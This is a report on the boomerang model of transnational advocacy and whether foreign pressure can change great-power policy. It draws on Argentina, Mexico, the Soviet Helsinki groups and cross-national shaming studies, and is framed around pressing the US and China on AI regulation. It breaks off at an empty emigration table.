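# Does the boomerang pattern of transnational advocacy work against great powers? The United States, China and AI

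## What is the boomerang pattern, and what does it need to work?

The boomerang pattern is a model of how activists can change their own government's conduct through pressure from abroad. When a government ignores or represses a group of its citizens, the group looks for allies in other countries, who bring the demand back by getting foreign governments or international bodies to press the group's government. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, two American political scientists, named the pattern in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. Twenty years later, Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito still treated the book as the foundation for research on the subject in *Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2018).

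Much of the evidence for the model comes from weak or middling states, many of them in Latin America. It is less clear whether the model holds for a great power, meaning a state that can hurt most possible opponents more than they can hurt it, and that can block action in international bodies. The United States and China are great powers, and they lead the development of artificial intelligence. People in many countries want those two governments to control AI more tightly. Whether the boomerang can help them depends on whether foreign pressure can change policy in Washington or Beijing.

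### How a demand travels

Keck and Sikkink's diagram of the pattern starts in the target state, the one whose conduct a campaign tries to change. Activists there cannot get what they want from their government, so they turn to a transnational advocacy network. This is a group of people and organisations in several countries who share values and a way of talking about the problem, and who regularly exchange information and services. Its members may be non-governmental organisations (NGOs), foundations, journalists, churches, trade unions or sympathetic officials. Members in a second country, the ally state, lobby their own government and sometimes an international organisation. That government or organisation then presses the target state.

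Activists in the target state and the network's foreign members need each other. The activists supply testimony, and their involvement makes it credible that the foreigners are campaigning with them and not merely on their behalf. The foreign members supply money and access to officials whom the activists could not otherwise reach.

In a later essay, *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition*, Sikkink (2005) argues that whether activists take this route depends on how open institutions are to them, at home and internationally.

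| Channels at home | Channels abroad | What activists tend to do | Sikkink's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Little, with poor odds | Abortion rights campaigns in Latin America |
| Closed | Open | Use the boomerang | Argentine human rights groups under military rule |
| Open | Closed | Defend laws at home that an international body might overturn | Opponents of the World Trade Organization |
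| Open | Open | Work mainly at home and keep foreign allies in reserve | Argentine human rights groups after 1983 |

Whether a country is a democracy is only a rough guide to where it belongs in this table, because openness varies by issue. After Chile returned to democracy, an amnesty law still kept the military regime's crimes out of its courts. Chilean activists took their case to a court in Spain, and in 1998 British police arrested the former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, in London. The American movement against the Iraq war is harder to place, because Sikkink counts its domestic channels as formally open but calls them "rather deaf to its demands".

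Channels abroad can be closed too. In the 1960s, protocol at the United Nations Human Rights Commission barred speakers from naming countries that violated rights. Resolution 1503, in 1970, let the UN receive complaints about particular countries, and from 1977 the Commission added investigators and working groups to which NGOs could send evidence. Human rights organisations and friendly governments had pushed for these investigators, so activists helped build the route that later campaigns used.

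Repression drives activists to seek help abroad, but enough of it leaves nobody able to do so. In Guatemala in the 1980s, according to Sikkink, the violence was so severe that domestic NGOs could not function, and their foreign links stayed weak.

### Leverage, and the conditions for success

Outside pressure works through leverage, which Keck and Sikkink divide into two kinds. Material leverage is the power to impose or withhold money, trade, weapons, technology or votes in international bodies. Moral leverage is the power to embarrass a government that cares about its standing or has made promises it is breaking. A signed treaty or public pledge helps with moral leverage because campaigners can compare what the government promised with what it does.

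In Keck and Sikkink's account, a target is vulnerable when outsiders have leverage over it and it is sensitive to that leverage. If either is missing, a campaign may fail. A government may depend on foreign loans but prefer losing them to changing its policy, or it may have signed human rights treaties but not care when others point out that it violates them. Outsiders tend to have less leverage over great powers, and great powers tend to be less sensitive to it.

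Keck and Sikkink also argue that networks work best when they are dense, with many members, strong ties and reliable exchange of information. Networks are also more effective on two kinds of issue. One is bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short, clear chain of causes links the harm to someone responsible. The other is the denial of legal equality, as in the campaigns against slavery and apartheid. They reason that people in very different cultures recognise both as wrongs. Campaigners can sometimes make the chain of causes look shorter. The boycott of Nestlé persuaded many people that the company's marketing of infant formula was killing babies, although poverty and dirty water also contributed. A campaign about a danger that has not yet harmed anyone starts at a disadvantage.

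### Argentina: a loan and an inspection

The Argentine armed forces seized power on 24 March 1976. Over the following years they abducted thousands of people, killed most of them in secret and denied having held them. Argentines called these victims the disappeared. The courts gave relatives almost no help, so relatives and exiles took their evidence abroad. Amnesty International, the London-based human rights organisation, sent a mission in November 1976 and published a report the following March that included names of the disappeared. The names were important because the junta claimed to know nothing about these people.

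The new American president, Jimmy Carter, had made human rights a theme of his foreign policy, and in 1977 his administration cut planned military aid to Argentina. Congress went further by halting arms sales. The *Department of State Release of Documents on Argentina* dates that halt to August 1977, with effect from 1 October 1978, and describes officials who disagreed about tactics.

In July 1978 the Export-Import Bank, the federal agency that finances American exports, cancelled a loan that the American manufacturer Allis-Chalmers needed for its bid to work on the Yacyretá dam in Argentina. According to CADAL's account of the dictatorship, *Los derechos humanos y la politica economica bajo la dictadura militar argentina*, the Carter administration's conditions for granting the loan included a visit by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, the investigating body of the Organization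 of American States.

On 4 September 1978 Vice President Walter Mondale met General Jorge Videla, the Argentine president, in Rome. According to the Office of the Vice President's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1978), Videla complained that refused loans were turning Argentine businessmen against the United States. Mondale replied that if the two governments could turn things around, "we could move ahead, for example, on Allis-Chalmers". A State Department cable on the talks records that Videla confirmed he would receive the Commission and meant to announce it before 1 October, the day the arms halt took effect. Mondale pointed out that the bank had to decide on the loan by 15 September, when the bids for the dam were due.

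Keck and Sikkink describe this as a trade, but Mondale denied a link. In another American record, published by the National Security Archive in Washington, he asks for the visit, mentions the loan and then says that the United States "would not link Argentine actions with our own". The denial looks like a courtesy to a general who had just told him that Argentines could not tolerate intervention. In a memo released by the ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, military training could likewise go ahead once Argentina and the Commission had agreed on a visit.

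The Commission came in September 1979, took complaints from thousands of people and published a damning report the next year. The documents are strong evidence that American pressure produced the visit, but much weaker evidence that the pressure ended the killing. Most of the disappearances happened in 1976 and 1977, and the numbers were already falling sharply in 1978, by which time the army had broken the guerrilla groups it claimed to be fighting. Keck and Sikkink also partly credit foreign pressure for that fall, but the army's victory is a serious alternative explanation.

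It also matters that the ally was the United States, which controlled the loan, the weapons and the training. Argentina could do little to hurt it in return. Even so, the pressure had a downside for Washington, since an American company stood to lose the contract.

### Mexico: abuses without a network

Keck and Sikkink use Mexico to test what happens when the network is missing. In October 1968, ten days before the Olympic Games opened in Mexico City, soldiers fired on a student demonstration in the city's Tlatelolco district and killed many people (the number is still disputed). Foreign governments barely reacted. In the 1970s the security forces made several hundred people disappear, and this also drew little notice abroad.

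Mexico's abuses were on a smaller scale than Argentina's, and its civilian government had a good reputation for sheltering exiles from Latin American dictatorships. Both facts probably protected it. Keck and Sikkink put more weight on the shortage of groups to report the abuses. Mexico had only a handful of human rights organisations at the start of the 1980s, and the foreign groups that documented Argentina's disappeared paid it little attention.

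That changed over the decade, as Mexicans founded dozens of new organisations and foreign ones took an interest. In 1990 Americas Watch, an American human rights group, published a critical report on Mexico while the Mexican and American governments were preparing to negotiate a free trade agreement. That June President Carlos Salinas created a national human rights commission. No ally state had imposed a sanction, but Salinas had reason to fear that bad publicity would lose votes for the agreement in the American Congress.

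The comparison supports the claim that a network is necessary, but two countries are too few to prove it. It also shows that a success can be modest: Mexico's commission for receiving complaints was a real change in procedure, but police and soldiers continued to abuse people after it was created.

### Variants of the model

Later writers have found campaigns that run in other directions. Shareen Hertel's *Unexpected Power* (2006) describes an outside-in pattern, in which foreigners start the campaign and the people it is meant to help join later or object, as Bangladeshi groups did when Americans threatened to boycott clothes sewn by children. In her dual-target pattern, activists press decision-makers in two countries at once. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) covers international NGOs that are blocked at the international level and campaign through local partners to change policy there.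 Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito add the "multiple boomerang", in which NGOs in several countries press their own governments at the same time, as Latin American groups did to defend the Inter-American Commission from attacks by governments in the region. For activists with open channels at home, Sikkink proposes the insider-outsider coalition. Her example is again Videla, whom an Argentine court convicted in 1985 and a president pardoned in 1990. Lawyers for the Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, who were searching for children taken from the disappeared, noticed that the country's amnesty laws did not cover the kidnapping of babies and built cases on that charge. In June 1998 a judge loyal to President Carlos Menem ordered Videla's detention in such a case, a few hours before Menem was due to meet a French president who wanted another Argentine officer extradited. The Argentines had done the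 legal work, and Sikkink infers from the timing that foreign pressure provided the final push. She regards the boomerang as a second-best tactic, which activists sensibly put aside when politics at home opens up. American advocates, who can lobby Congress and sue in court, may therefore seldom need it.

### Five questions for each case

Keck and Sikkink's conditions do not provide a test that can be applied in the same way to the Soviet Union, China and the United States. This report therefore compares the three using the five questions below, which were written for this purpose and do not come from any published work.

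1. **Did the government block activists at home?** Prison and censorship count, and so does a law that shuts one issue out of the courts. Losing a vote after a fair hearing does not.
2. **Did an ally state take up the cause?** Support from foreign NGOs or newspapers is a step towards this, but the model needs a government or an international body that acts.
3. **Did the ally have leverage, and did it use it?** Many governments hold something that a target wants and never put it at risk, often because they fear what the target would do in return.
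4. **Did the target change?** Keck and Sikkink separate several stages of influence: an issue gets onto the agenda, governments change what they say, then their procedures, then their policies and finally their behaviour. Mexico's commission belongs to the middle of that range, and a campaign can stall there for years.
5. **Would it have changed anyway?** This is usually the hardest to answer. The useful evidence is the order of events, the other pressures on the government at the time and, where archives have opened, what its officials said to one another.

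## Why would a great power be harder to move than a weak state?

Weak leverage over great powers and their low sensitivity to it matter at the last stage of a campaign, when pressure reaches the target. A great power can also stop a campaign much earlier by giving foreign governments good reasons not to take it up. This makes failures harder to interpret, because a government's policy stays the same whether it resisted pressure or never faced any.

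### Where the chain can break

If the roles in the Argentine case had been reversed, and American activists in 1978 had asked Argentina to press the Carter administration, Argentina would have had no loan to refuse Washington and could have lost its own. This is asymmetric dependence, in which two states both gain from a relationship but one would lose much more if it ended. The state that would lose less has the leverage. Size is only a rough guide to which state that is, since a small country may be the only supplier of something the larger one cannot quickly replace. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito also point out that the world has become more multipolar since Keck and Sikkink wrote. A target with several possible lenders or customers has less to fear from losing one.

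Retaliation means the penalties that a target imposes on a state, organisation or person for applying pressure, such as tariffs, cancelled contracts or refused visas. Washington, for example, has threatened tariffs over other countries' technology rules. Often the target does not need to threaten anything. In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) use the term "dependence network" for the partners with whom a state has valuable exchanges that would be damaging to break off. A government anticipates how those partners might react and adjusts its behaviour beforehand. If few cases of retaliation are recorded, this may therefore be because potential allies kept quiet.

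Terman and Voeten use Saudi Arabia to show how a state that has things Western governments want can escape criticism, even though it is not a great power. In 2015, leaked documents revealed that Britain had traded votes with Saudi Arabia so that both would win seats on the United Nations Human Rights Council. When an interviewer pressed David Cameron, then the British prime minister, about the deal, he said that Britain had a relationship with Saudi Arabia.

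Great powers can also block international bodies. The United States, China and Russia each hold a veto in the UN Security Council, so it cannot impose binding sanctions on any of them without that country's consent. The Human Rights Council has 47 member states and no veto, so a government that wants to avoid censure there has to collect votes. Its predecessor, the Human Rights Commission, had the same weakness, and UN secretary-general Kofi Annan concluded in 2005 that states had been joining it to protect themselves from criticism or to criticise others. Research that Terman and Voeten cite treats a condemnation by the Commission as evidence of isolation as well as abuse, since it showed that a government lacked the support to prevent it, and international lenders took notice for that reason. A great power rarely has trouble finding that support.

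The last weak point is public opinion in the target state. Foreign criticism, especially from a rival, can make a policy more popular at home. Terman, in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), finds that adversaries are quick to condemn abuses and often provoke a counterproductive response. In an essay for Public Seminar, she cites US Senator Ted Cruz's 2014 proposal to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by suggesting "Snowden Street" for the American embassy's address in Beijing, after the contractor who had leaked American surveillance secrets. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito describe a related tactic, in which nationalist leaders attack transnational networks to discredit the local groups that work with them.

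A target can also cut off its activists from their foreign supporters, but weak states can do this too. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* that 130 countries restrict NGOs' access to foreign funding.

### Two conditions, worked with numbers

Two conditions bring these obstacles together. They are a reading aid, not a finding from the literature, and the numbers below are invented.

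- **The ally presses** only if its gain from pressing exceeds its cost of pressing plus the retaliation it expects.
- **The target yields** only if the loss that outsiders impose on it exceeds the value it places on the policy.

The ally's gain may be progress on a cause its leaders believe in, or approval from its own voters. Expected retaliation is the chance of retaliation multiplied by the damage it would do. All amounts are in the same arbitrary units.

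| | Weak target | Strong target |
|---|---|---|
| Ally's gain from pressing | 10 | 10 |
| Ally's cost of pressing | 3 | 6 |
| Expected retaliation | 10% × 10 = 1 | 50% × 40 = 20 |
| Does the ally press? | Yes: 10 is more than 4 | No: 10 is less than 26 |
| Loss the ally can impose | 30 | 8 |
| Value of the policy to the target | 20 | 50 |
| Would the target yield to pressure? | Yes: 30 is more than 20 | No: 8 is less than 50 |

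The strong target is safe because the activists' potential ally stays out, and even if the ally did apply pressure, the sanction would be too small to change the target's policy. A weak target can also refuse. If it valued its policy at 40, it would accept the loss of 30 and keep the policy. Something like this may have happened in Argentina, where the junta allowed an inspection visit in exchange for the loan but did not clearly stop the killing.

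In this example, a great power might still give way on a minor matter. Suppose campaigners ask for something it values at only 5. It has less reason to retaliate over something minor, so let the expected retaliation be 10% × 20 = 2. The ally's gain of 10 now exceeds the 8 it expects to lose, and the loss of 8 that it can impose on the great power exceeds 5. One ally may therefore be enough to win a small concession, such as the release of a prisoner or an invitation to inspectors, from a government that would not move on a central policy.

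A coalition of ten allies, each imposing a loss of 8, could inflict a total loss of 80 on the strong target, well above the 50 at which it values its policy. Retaliating against ten partners at once would hurt the target too, so suppose that each ally expects only 3 in retaliation. Each would then lose 9 to gain 10, and all ten would be willing to press. But nine allies could still impose 72, so an ally that cares only about the result can stay out and avoid losing 9. Every member becomes indispensable only when the coalition has shrunk to seven, because seven can impose 56 and six only 48. The target can also break up the coalition by threatening individual members. Raising one ally's expected retaliation from 3 to 5 increases its loss to 11, which gives it a reason to leave.

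On the ally's side, *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions* uses data on pairs of countries and finds that work by international human rights NGOs makes sanctions against repressive governments more likely. Liou, in *Three Essays on the Initiation and Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, finds that human rights advocacy raises support for such sanctions among Americans, mostly because they worry about their country's reputation. He also finds that governments facing mass protest or a hostile legislature are more inclined to use sanctions as a distraction. An ally can therefore have domestic reasons to press a government that it expects to ignore the pressure.

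Liou, Murdie and Peksen (2023), in *Pressures From Home and Abroad*, find that sanctions help nonviolent campaigns inside the target state succeed, particularly when several countries impose them or when they are costly. This suggests why great powers are harder to move, since their partners are reluctant to start costly sanctions that involve several countries.

### The case for moral leverage

This picture is arguably too bleak. Great powers sign treaties and make speeches about their principles, and campaigners can hold them to both. They need things that smaller states can refuse, such as airfields, intelligence and votes. They also compete for status, and a government that wants others to follow its lead has some reason to avoid looking hypocritical. Moral pressure is also easier for an ally to apply, since a critical speech does not require it to give up any trade. In terms of the two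 conditions, embarrassment adds to the target's loss while adding little to the ally's.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which every UN member submits its human rights record for review by the others. The reviewers make recommendations, and the government under review must say publicly which ones it accepts. It then has about four and a half years to act on them before its next review. Terman and Voeten analysed more than 40,000 recommendations from the first two rounds, starting in 2008, and measured four kinds of tie between the reviewing and reviewed states: political affinity, military alliance, arms sales and aid.

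They found that states were more lenient with their partners. But when partners did criticise, the reviewed government accepted their recommendations more often than substantively identical ones from states with weaker ties. They argue that governments expect criticism from enemies and can dismiss it as politics, whereas criticism from a friend signals that the relationship may suffer.

This supports the idea that words can matter without sanctions, but applying it to great powers raises two problems. The study measures whether governments accepted recommendations, and Terman and Voeten say it cannot show whether they changed their conduct at home. The mechanism also depends on the target wanting to keep the relationship. A great power's allies often need it more than it needs them, so their displeasure should matter less than the average in the data suggests. The governments Washington is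 most likely to listen to are also among those with the most to lose by annoying it.

The subject of the criticism also matters. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021) uses the same reviews and finds that states' willingness to criticise partners over a violation depends on how sensitive they think the issue is for the target. If this pattern extends beyond human rights, allies will speak up most readily about issues a great power does not consider vital. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to put advanced AI in that category.

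Treaty commitments may give campaigners less leverage than they hope. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) found that public criticism worked no better on governments that had ratified human rights treaties, or on democracies, than on other governments. Among governments that were publicly shamed, those that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture were more likely than non-ratifiers to kill more of their citizens afterwards. One possible reason is that some governments sign treaties because they do not expect anyone to enforce them.

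### What the cross-country studies found

Great powers do not escape publicity, and NGOs are quite willing to name them. Hafner-Burton cites an analysis of 148 countries from 1986 to 2000 in which Amnesty International reported more on powerful states. In 2000, Amnesty's ten most intensive campaigns included China, Russia, Britain and the United States, although Britain and the United States scored well on the usual measures of repression. She also cites work on the UN Human Rights Commission from 1977 to 2001, which found that power politics and partisan ties mattered less to the Commission's choice of targets after the Cold War. Treaty commitments mattered more, though military capabilities also played a part. The step from an NGO's report to a foreign government's action looks most fragile.

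Hafner-Burton studied what happens to governments after they are publicly shamed for abuses, using data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted shaming from three sources: Amnesty's press releases and reports, articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission. She then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate contribution of each factor, to relate one year's shaming to the next year's abuses. She also accounted for earlier abuses, wealth, population, war, democracy and treaty membership.

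Political terror, her term for killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, did not generally fall. Torture and disappearances tended to rise, although the effect was small. On a 0-to-2 torture scale, a country criticised by all three sources scored about 0.14 worse the following year than one criticised by none.

Hafner-Burton concludes that governments often do improve political rights, such as fair elections, after criticism, but the evidence is weaker than her summary suggests. In her basic model the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. It became clearer when she corrected for how organisations choose their targets, and when she looked three and five years ahead.

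She offers two explanations for the split. A leader may find it easier to pass an election law than to control every police station, and some leaders may use violence to cancel out the effect of reforms they made under pressure. She also warns that publicity may not have caused the terror that follows it. Campaigners go where things are getting worse, and statistical corrections cannot fully remove that problem.

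The political scientists Murdie and Davis reached a more hopeful result in *Shaming and Blaming* (2012) by asking who else was involved. Their summary for OpenGlobalRights describes a sample of about 130 states from 1992 to 2004, roughly 1,300 country-years (one country observed for one year). They used Reuters reports to record which human rights organisation had done what to which government. Criticism from these organisations alone did not improve the treatment of people in the target state. It did help where rights organisations were also present inside the country, or where foreign governments, international bodies or outside individuals added their own criticism, and it helped more where both conditions were met.

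Of the two, outside pressure mattered more. Murdie and Davis found that where it was strong, improvement was likely even without rights organisations inside the country. This comes close to confirming the boomerang pattern directly, but it holds only where third parties join in, and they are probably most willing to do so against governments that cannot punish them. The finding concerns what happens once third parties apply pressure, so it leaves open whether a campaign against a great power would get them to do so.

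*The Path of the Boomerang* (Allendoerfer, Murdie and Welch, 2020) uses a mediation model to separate the direct effect of NGO campaigns on human rights from the effect that passes through sanctions and military interventions by powerful states. The campaigns improved human rights conditions overall, but the sanctions and interventions they prompted took away some of the gain.

This seems to contradict the earlier study, on which Murdie also worked. One difference is that the 2012 study counted criticism by third parties as pressure, while the later one counted only costly measures. Condemnation may help even if sanctions make things worse, for example by impoverishing ordinary people or giving a government an excuse for a crackdown. Or sanctions may fall mainly on governments that have already refused to change, which would make sanctions look harmful even if they were only late. Either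 way, the finding weakens the assumption that a campaign is more likely to succeed when its allies apply more force.

Jack Snyder (2019), a political scientist sceptical of shaming, thinks social science offers "at best tenuous support" for relying on it, and cites mixed results that include those of Hafner-Burton and of Murdie and Davis. His judgement seems a little harsh on Murdie and Davis, whose findings are consistent with what Keck and Sikkink predicted, but it is fair as a warning against expecting publicity to work by itself.

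### Too few great powers for statistics

None of these studies can settle whether foreign pressure works on great powers, because there are so few great powers. If the United States, China and Russia all appear in every year of Murdie and Davis's sample, they account for 39 of about 1,300 country-years, or 3 per cent. If a certain kind of pressure improved every other country's score by one point and had no effect on these three, the average improvement would be 0.97, and that figure alone would not show the exception. The 39 observations are also not independent. China had the same ruling party and much the same police in 1995 and 1996, so those two years are closer to one case than two.

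Hafner-Burton added a separate term to the model for each country that attracts unusual amounts of publicity, including China, Russia and the United States. The overall results were similar, so the average does not depend on a few famous targets. This does not show that shaming affects those countries in the same way as others. Each term adjusts the level of abuse the model predicts for that country, but the model still estimates a single effect of shaming for all countries. Testing for a difference would mean letting that effect vary for great powers, and with only three countries the answer would be very uncertain.

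Some studies cannot show whether a great power is harder to move because their samples leave it out. *The impact of human rights INGO shaming on humanitarian interventions* (Murdie and Peksen, 2014) found that shaming by NGOs made humanitarian military intervention more likely. Its sample was all non-Western countries from 1990 to 2005, so the United States could not appear as a target.

The statistics are more informative about the parts of the mechanism that do not depend on the target's size. They give some reason to expect that NGO criticism will achieve little unless others join it, that a state will listen to its friends more than its rivals, and that its friends will mostly keep quiet. Case histories also cover few great powers, but unlike yearly repression scores, they can show who pressed whom, in what order, and what officials on both sides were afraid of losing.

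## Did foreign pressure through the Helsinki accords change the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union is the strongest historical case for the view that the boomerang can work on a great power. It had a nuclear arsenal, a veto in the Security Council and a secret police, the KGB, that jailed the government's critics. Yet between 1986 and 1991 it freed political prisoners, let hundreds of thousands of people emigrate and held contested elections. Foreign campaigners had demanded the prisoners' release and freer emigration for more than a decade, but historians still disagree about how much of the change the campaigners caused.

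### The bargain of 1975

The leaders of 35 countries, including the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly all of Europe, signed the *Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1975) in Helsinki on 1 August. They agreed to treat existing frontiers as inviolable, to cooperate economically and to encourage the free movement of people and ideas. The Final Act was not a treaty, so no court could enforce it.

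Daniel Fried, a former American ambassador to Poland, explains the bargain in the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*. Moscow had proposed the conference because it wanted the West to accept the borders of 1945 and, by implication, Soviet control of Eastern Europe. It also wanted trade and credits. In return it pledged to respect human rights and accepted provisions on personal contacts and access to information. Soviet leaders had faced few consequences for breaking similar promises after the 1945 Yalta conference. Many American conservatives also expected the human rights language to be worthless, and they attacked President Gerald Ford for signing.

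The Soviet leadership then printed the full text of the accords in the newspapers, perhaps out of pride. In *The Human Rights Movement During Detente*, a chapter of her history of Soviet dissent, Ludmilla Alexeyeva (1984) recalls that readers were stunned to learn that their government had made international promises about their rights. Until then the authorities had published such agreements only in small special editions. Citizens began to cite Helsinki when officials refused their requests.

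The signatories had also agreed to meet again after two years to review how each was keeping its word. Sarah Snyder (2010), a historian of the Cold War (not Jack Snyder, the sceptic of shaming), argues that this promised review gave the monitoring groups their reason to exist. Somebody had to compile a record for the meeting, and Soviet diplomats would have to listen while others read it out.

### Orlov's idea

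Yuri Orlov, a physicist, appealed directly to the Soviet leadership in 1956 and again in 1973, and lost his job both times. According to Alexeyeva, he concluded that Soviet leaders would listen to their own citizens only if foreign governments acted as intermediaries. The Helsinki Final Act gave those governments a reason to do so. Its signatories had tied human rights to peace in Europe, so in Orlov's view the treatment of a Soviet prisoner was no longer a purely internal affair. Orlov had worked out the boomerang pattern 22 years before Keck and Sikkink named it.

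On 12 May 1976, at a press conference called by the physicist Andrei Sakharov, Orlov announced the Moscow Helsinki Group. Its eleven founders, Alexeyeva among them, invited complaints from the public and turned them into numbered documents addressed to the governments that had signed the Final Act. Alexeyeva recalled in The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1976 the Moscow Helsinki Group Was Founded* (2025) that the authorities intercepted the group's mail, so it asked foreign journalists to carry its reports abroad.

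The group first found an ally in the US Congress. Millicent Fenwick, a Republican congresswoman who had met Orlov in Moscow, introduced the bill that created the US Helsinki Commission, a body of senators, representatives and officials that monitored compliance with the Final Act. The Ford administration opposed it (Finch 2012, *A Dialogue on Human Rights*). Presidents Nixon and Ford had wanted to raise human rights quietly or not at all, to protect their working relationship with Moscow. Members of Congress did not have to negotiate with Soviet leaders, and they found dissidents easier to explain to voters than détente, the policy of relaxing tensions.

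The network then spread. Ukrainians, Lithuanians, Georgians and Armenians founded their own Helsinki groups within a year. After the first review meeting, in Belgrade, the chief American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, proposed a private American counterpart. The Ford Foundation gave $400,000 to start it, and it became Helsinki Watch, which later grew into Human Rights Watch. Snyder (2009), in *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War*, describes how Helsinki Watch staff turned the Moscow group's documents into research reports, placed photographs of imprisoned monitors in the press and lobbied diplomats in person at the meetings. In July 1979 they telephoned the Moscow group during a public ceremony in New York, and the line went dead after Sakharov's wife, Yelena Bonner, spoke briefly. National committees joined in an International Helsinki Federation in 1982.

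The documents also had an unplanned effect inside the country. Baptists, Pentecostalists, Ukrainian nationalists and refuseniks (Jews whom the state had refused permission to emigrate) all brought their cases to the Moscow group. By Alexeyeva's count, about 70 per cent of those who signed protests against political trials in 1968 were Muscovites. In 1977 and 1978, 73 per cent of those who signed protests over the arrests of group members came from outside Moscow, where signing was much more dangerous.

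### Repression while the world watched

The KGB had settled its policy on dissidents before the Moscow Helsinki Group existed. In December 1975, after the French and Italian Communist parties had criticised Soviet abuses, KGB chief Yuri Andropov reported to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. In the report, which is included in the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016), he counted 860 political prisoners and another 63,108 people who had received "prophylactic treatment", meaning warnings and intimidation short of arrest, between 1971 and 1974. He concluded that the authorities would have to keep jailing dissidents despite the attention abroad. Terman and Voeten's work suggests that governments take criticism from friends most seriously, but in this case it reached the Politburo and the policy stayed the same.

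The authorities warned Orlov within three days of the group's launch but held off on arrests until February 1977. Alexeyeva believes they hesitated to violate an agreement so openly when they hoped to gain from it. In January 1977, the State Department declared its confidence in Sakharov after a Soviet prosecutor threatened him. President Carter then said the department had done so without consulting him. Within weeks the KGB arrested Orlov and three other members of the Moscow and Ukrainian groups. Many dissidents blamed Carter's lack of firmness, while some people in the West began to argue that open sympathy put activists in danger.

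By the end of 1978 the authorities had arrested 15 members of the five Soviet groups. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five of internal exile. Alexeyeva calls the review meeting in Belgrade, which opened in October 1977, a great victory and a bitter lesson. For the first time, governments at an international meeting accused the Soviet Union of violating human rights, using complaints from Soviet citizens. But the European delegations could not agree to support the Americans, and the arrests continued. Alexeyeva thought Moscow had to choose between its prestige abroad and its control at home, and that it "preferred to sacrifice its prestige".

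The group prepared 26 documents for Belgrade and 138 for the meeting that opened in Madrid in 1980. By then few members were left to write them. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Moscow Helsinki Group* lists eleven members whom Soviet courts convicted between 1977 and 1981, and seven others who left the country, several of them under pressure. After August 1981 only three members remained free. Prosecutors used the group's own documents as the main evidence against one of them, Sophia Kallistratova, a 75-year-old lawyer. On 6 September 1982 the three announced that they could not go on, in a statement that the underground Chronicle of Current Events (1982) printed in *MHG 195, Sept ’82 (65.20)*. In 1985 the CIA advised the White House that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity. Judged only by events up to then, Helsinki would count as a failure.

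### What Moscow conceded, and for what

Mikhail Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985. Early in 1986 he released Anatoly Shcharansky, a founder of the Moscow group, in a prisoner exchange. That October he sent Orlov to the United States as part of a deal that ended a spy scandal and cleared the way for his summit with President Reagan at Reykjavik. In December he allowed Sakharov to return from exile in Gorky.

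The third review meeting had opened in Vienna that November. According to the Helsinki Commission's *Vienna Review Meeting of the CSCE* (1986), the Soviet Union and its allies came under the most concentrated attack on their human rights record since 1975. The commission also noted that the Soviet delegation had begun offering gestures intended to soften the criticism, including a proposal to hold a human rights conference in Moscow. Western delegates were suspicious. In the Los Angeles Times' *When Speeches End, Hard Job Begins at Helsinki Review Talks*, George Shultz, the American secretary of state, argues that a government cannot make up for broken promises with new ones.

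Governments could bargain over the Moscow conference because the CSCE worked by consensus and any participant could refuse. Andrei Zagorski (2006), drawing partly on his own journal from the time, records in *The Clash between Moscow and the Human Dimension of the CSCE* that the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to attend only if Moscow first freed all political prisoners, approved the exit applications it had previously refused, wrote the new policy into law and let independent groups into the meetings. Shultz had set out specific terms in a private letter to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. According to *Advancing the Helsinki Process*, an article on the Vienna talks, some of these terms came from a reluctant Margaret Thatcher.

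Moscow also wanted negotiations on conventional forces in Europe. The Helsinki Commission (1987) reports that in late 1987 Soviet delegates accepted Western proposals on military security while progress on human rights was slow. The meeting closed in January 1989, more than two years after it began, with agreement on both subjects and a Moscow conference scheduled for September 1991.

Some of the results can be counted. The Soviet authorities reviewed the old exit refusals within six months, as promised, and approved 1,556 of 1,855 cases, or 84 per cent. Total emigration, including Jews, ethnic Germans and Armenians, rose from 108,000 in 1988 to 230,000 in 1989. Officials lifted restrictions on foreign periodicals and photocopiers, and registered 2,235 new religious communities in the first eight months of 1989.

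The number of political prisoners is harder to establish. In January 1989 a British MP, David Atkinson, told the House of Commons that several hundred political and religious prisoners remained, not the few dozen that others had suggested (Hansard 1989). A month later the chairman of the US Helsinki Commission spoke of more than 130 (*Implementation of the Helsinki Accords*, 1989). Both figures are well below the 860 that Andropov reported in 1975, although the KGB and its critics would not have counted the same people.

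Zagorski also shows how much resistance remained inside the Soviet state. On 24 January 1989 the Politburo recommended that ministries apply the Vienna commitments at once. Hours later someone cut the recommendation from the version for the television news, and Shevardnadze had to intervene to restore it. In April, while he and Gorbachev were in London, other leaders added an article on "defaming the state" to a reform of the criminal code. The new law on leaving the country did not pass until May 1991, and its authors set it to take effect only in 1993. Most of the change therefore rested on political decisions that a later leader could have reversed.

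### Trade conditions and emigration

The Soviet Union also faced foreign pressure outside the Helsinki process. In the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, Congress denied normal tariff rates and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Leading dissidents supported the amendment, while Nixon and Ford opposed it. Because it put economic pressure on one measurable policy, yearly emigration figures offer a rough test of its effect. The totals below, in thousands, are sums of the figures by destination for Jews and their relatives in Tolts (2019), *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*.

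| Year | Emigrants | Year | Emigrants | Year | Emigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
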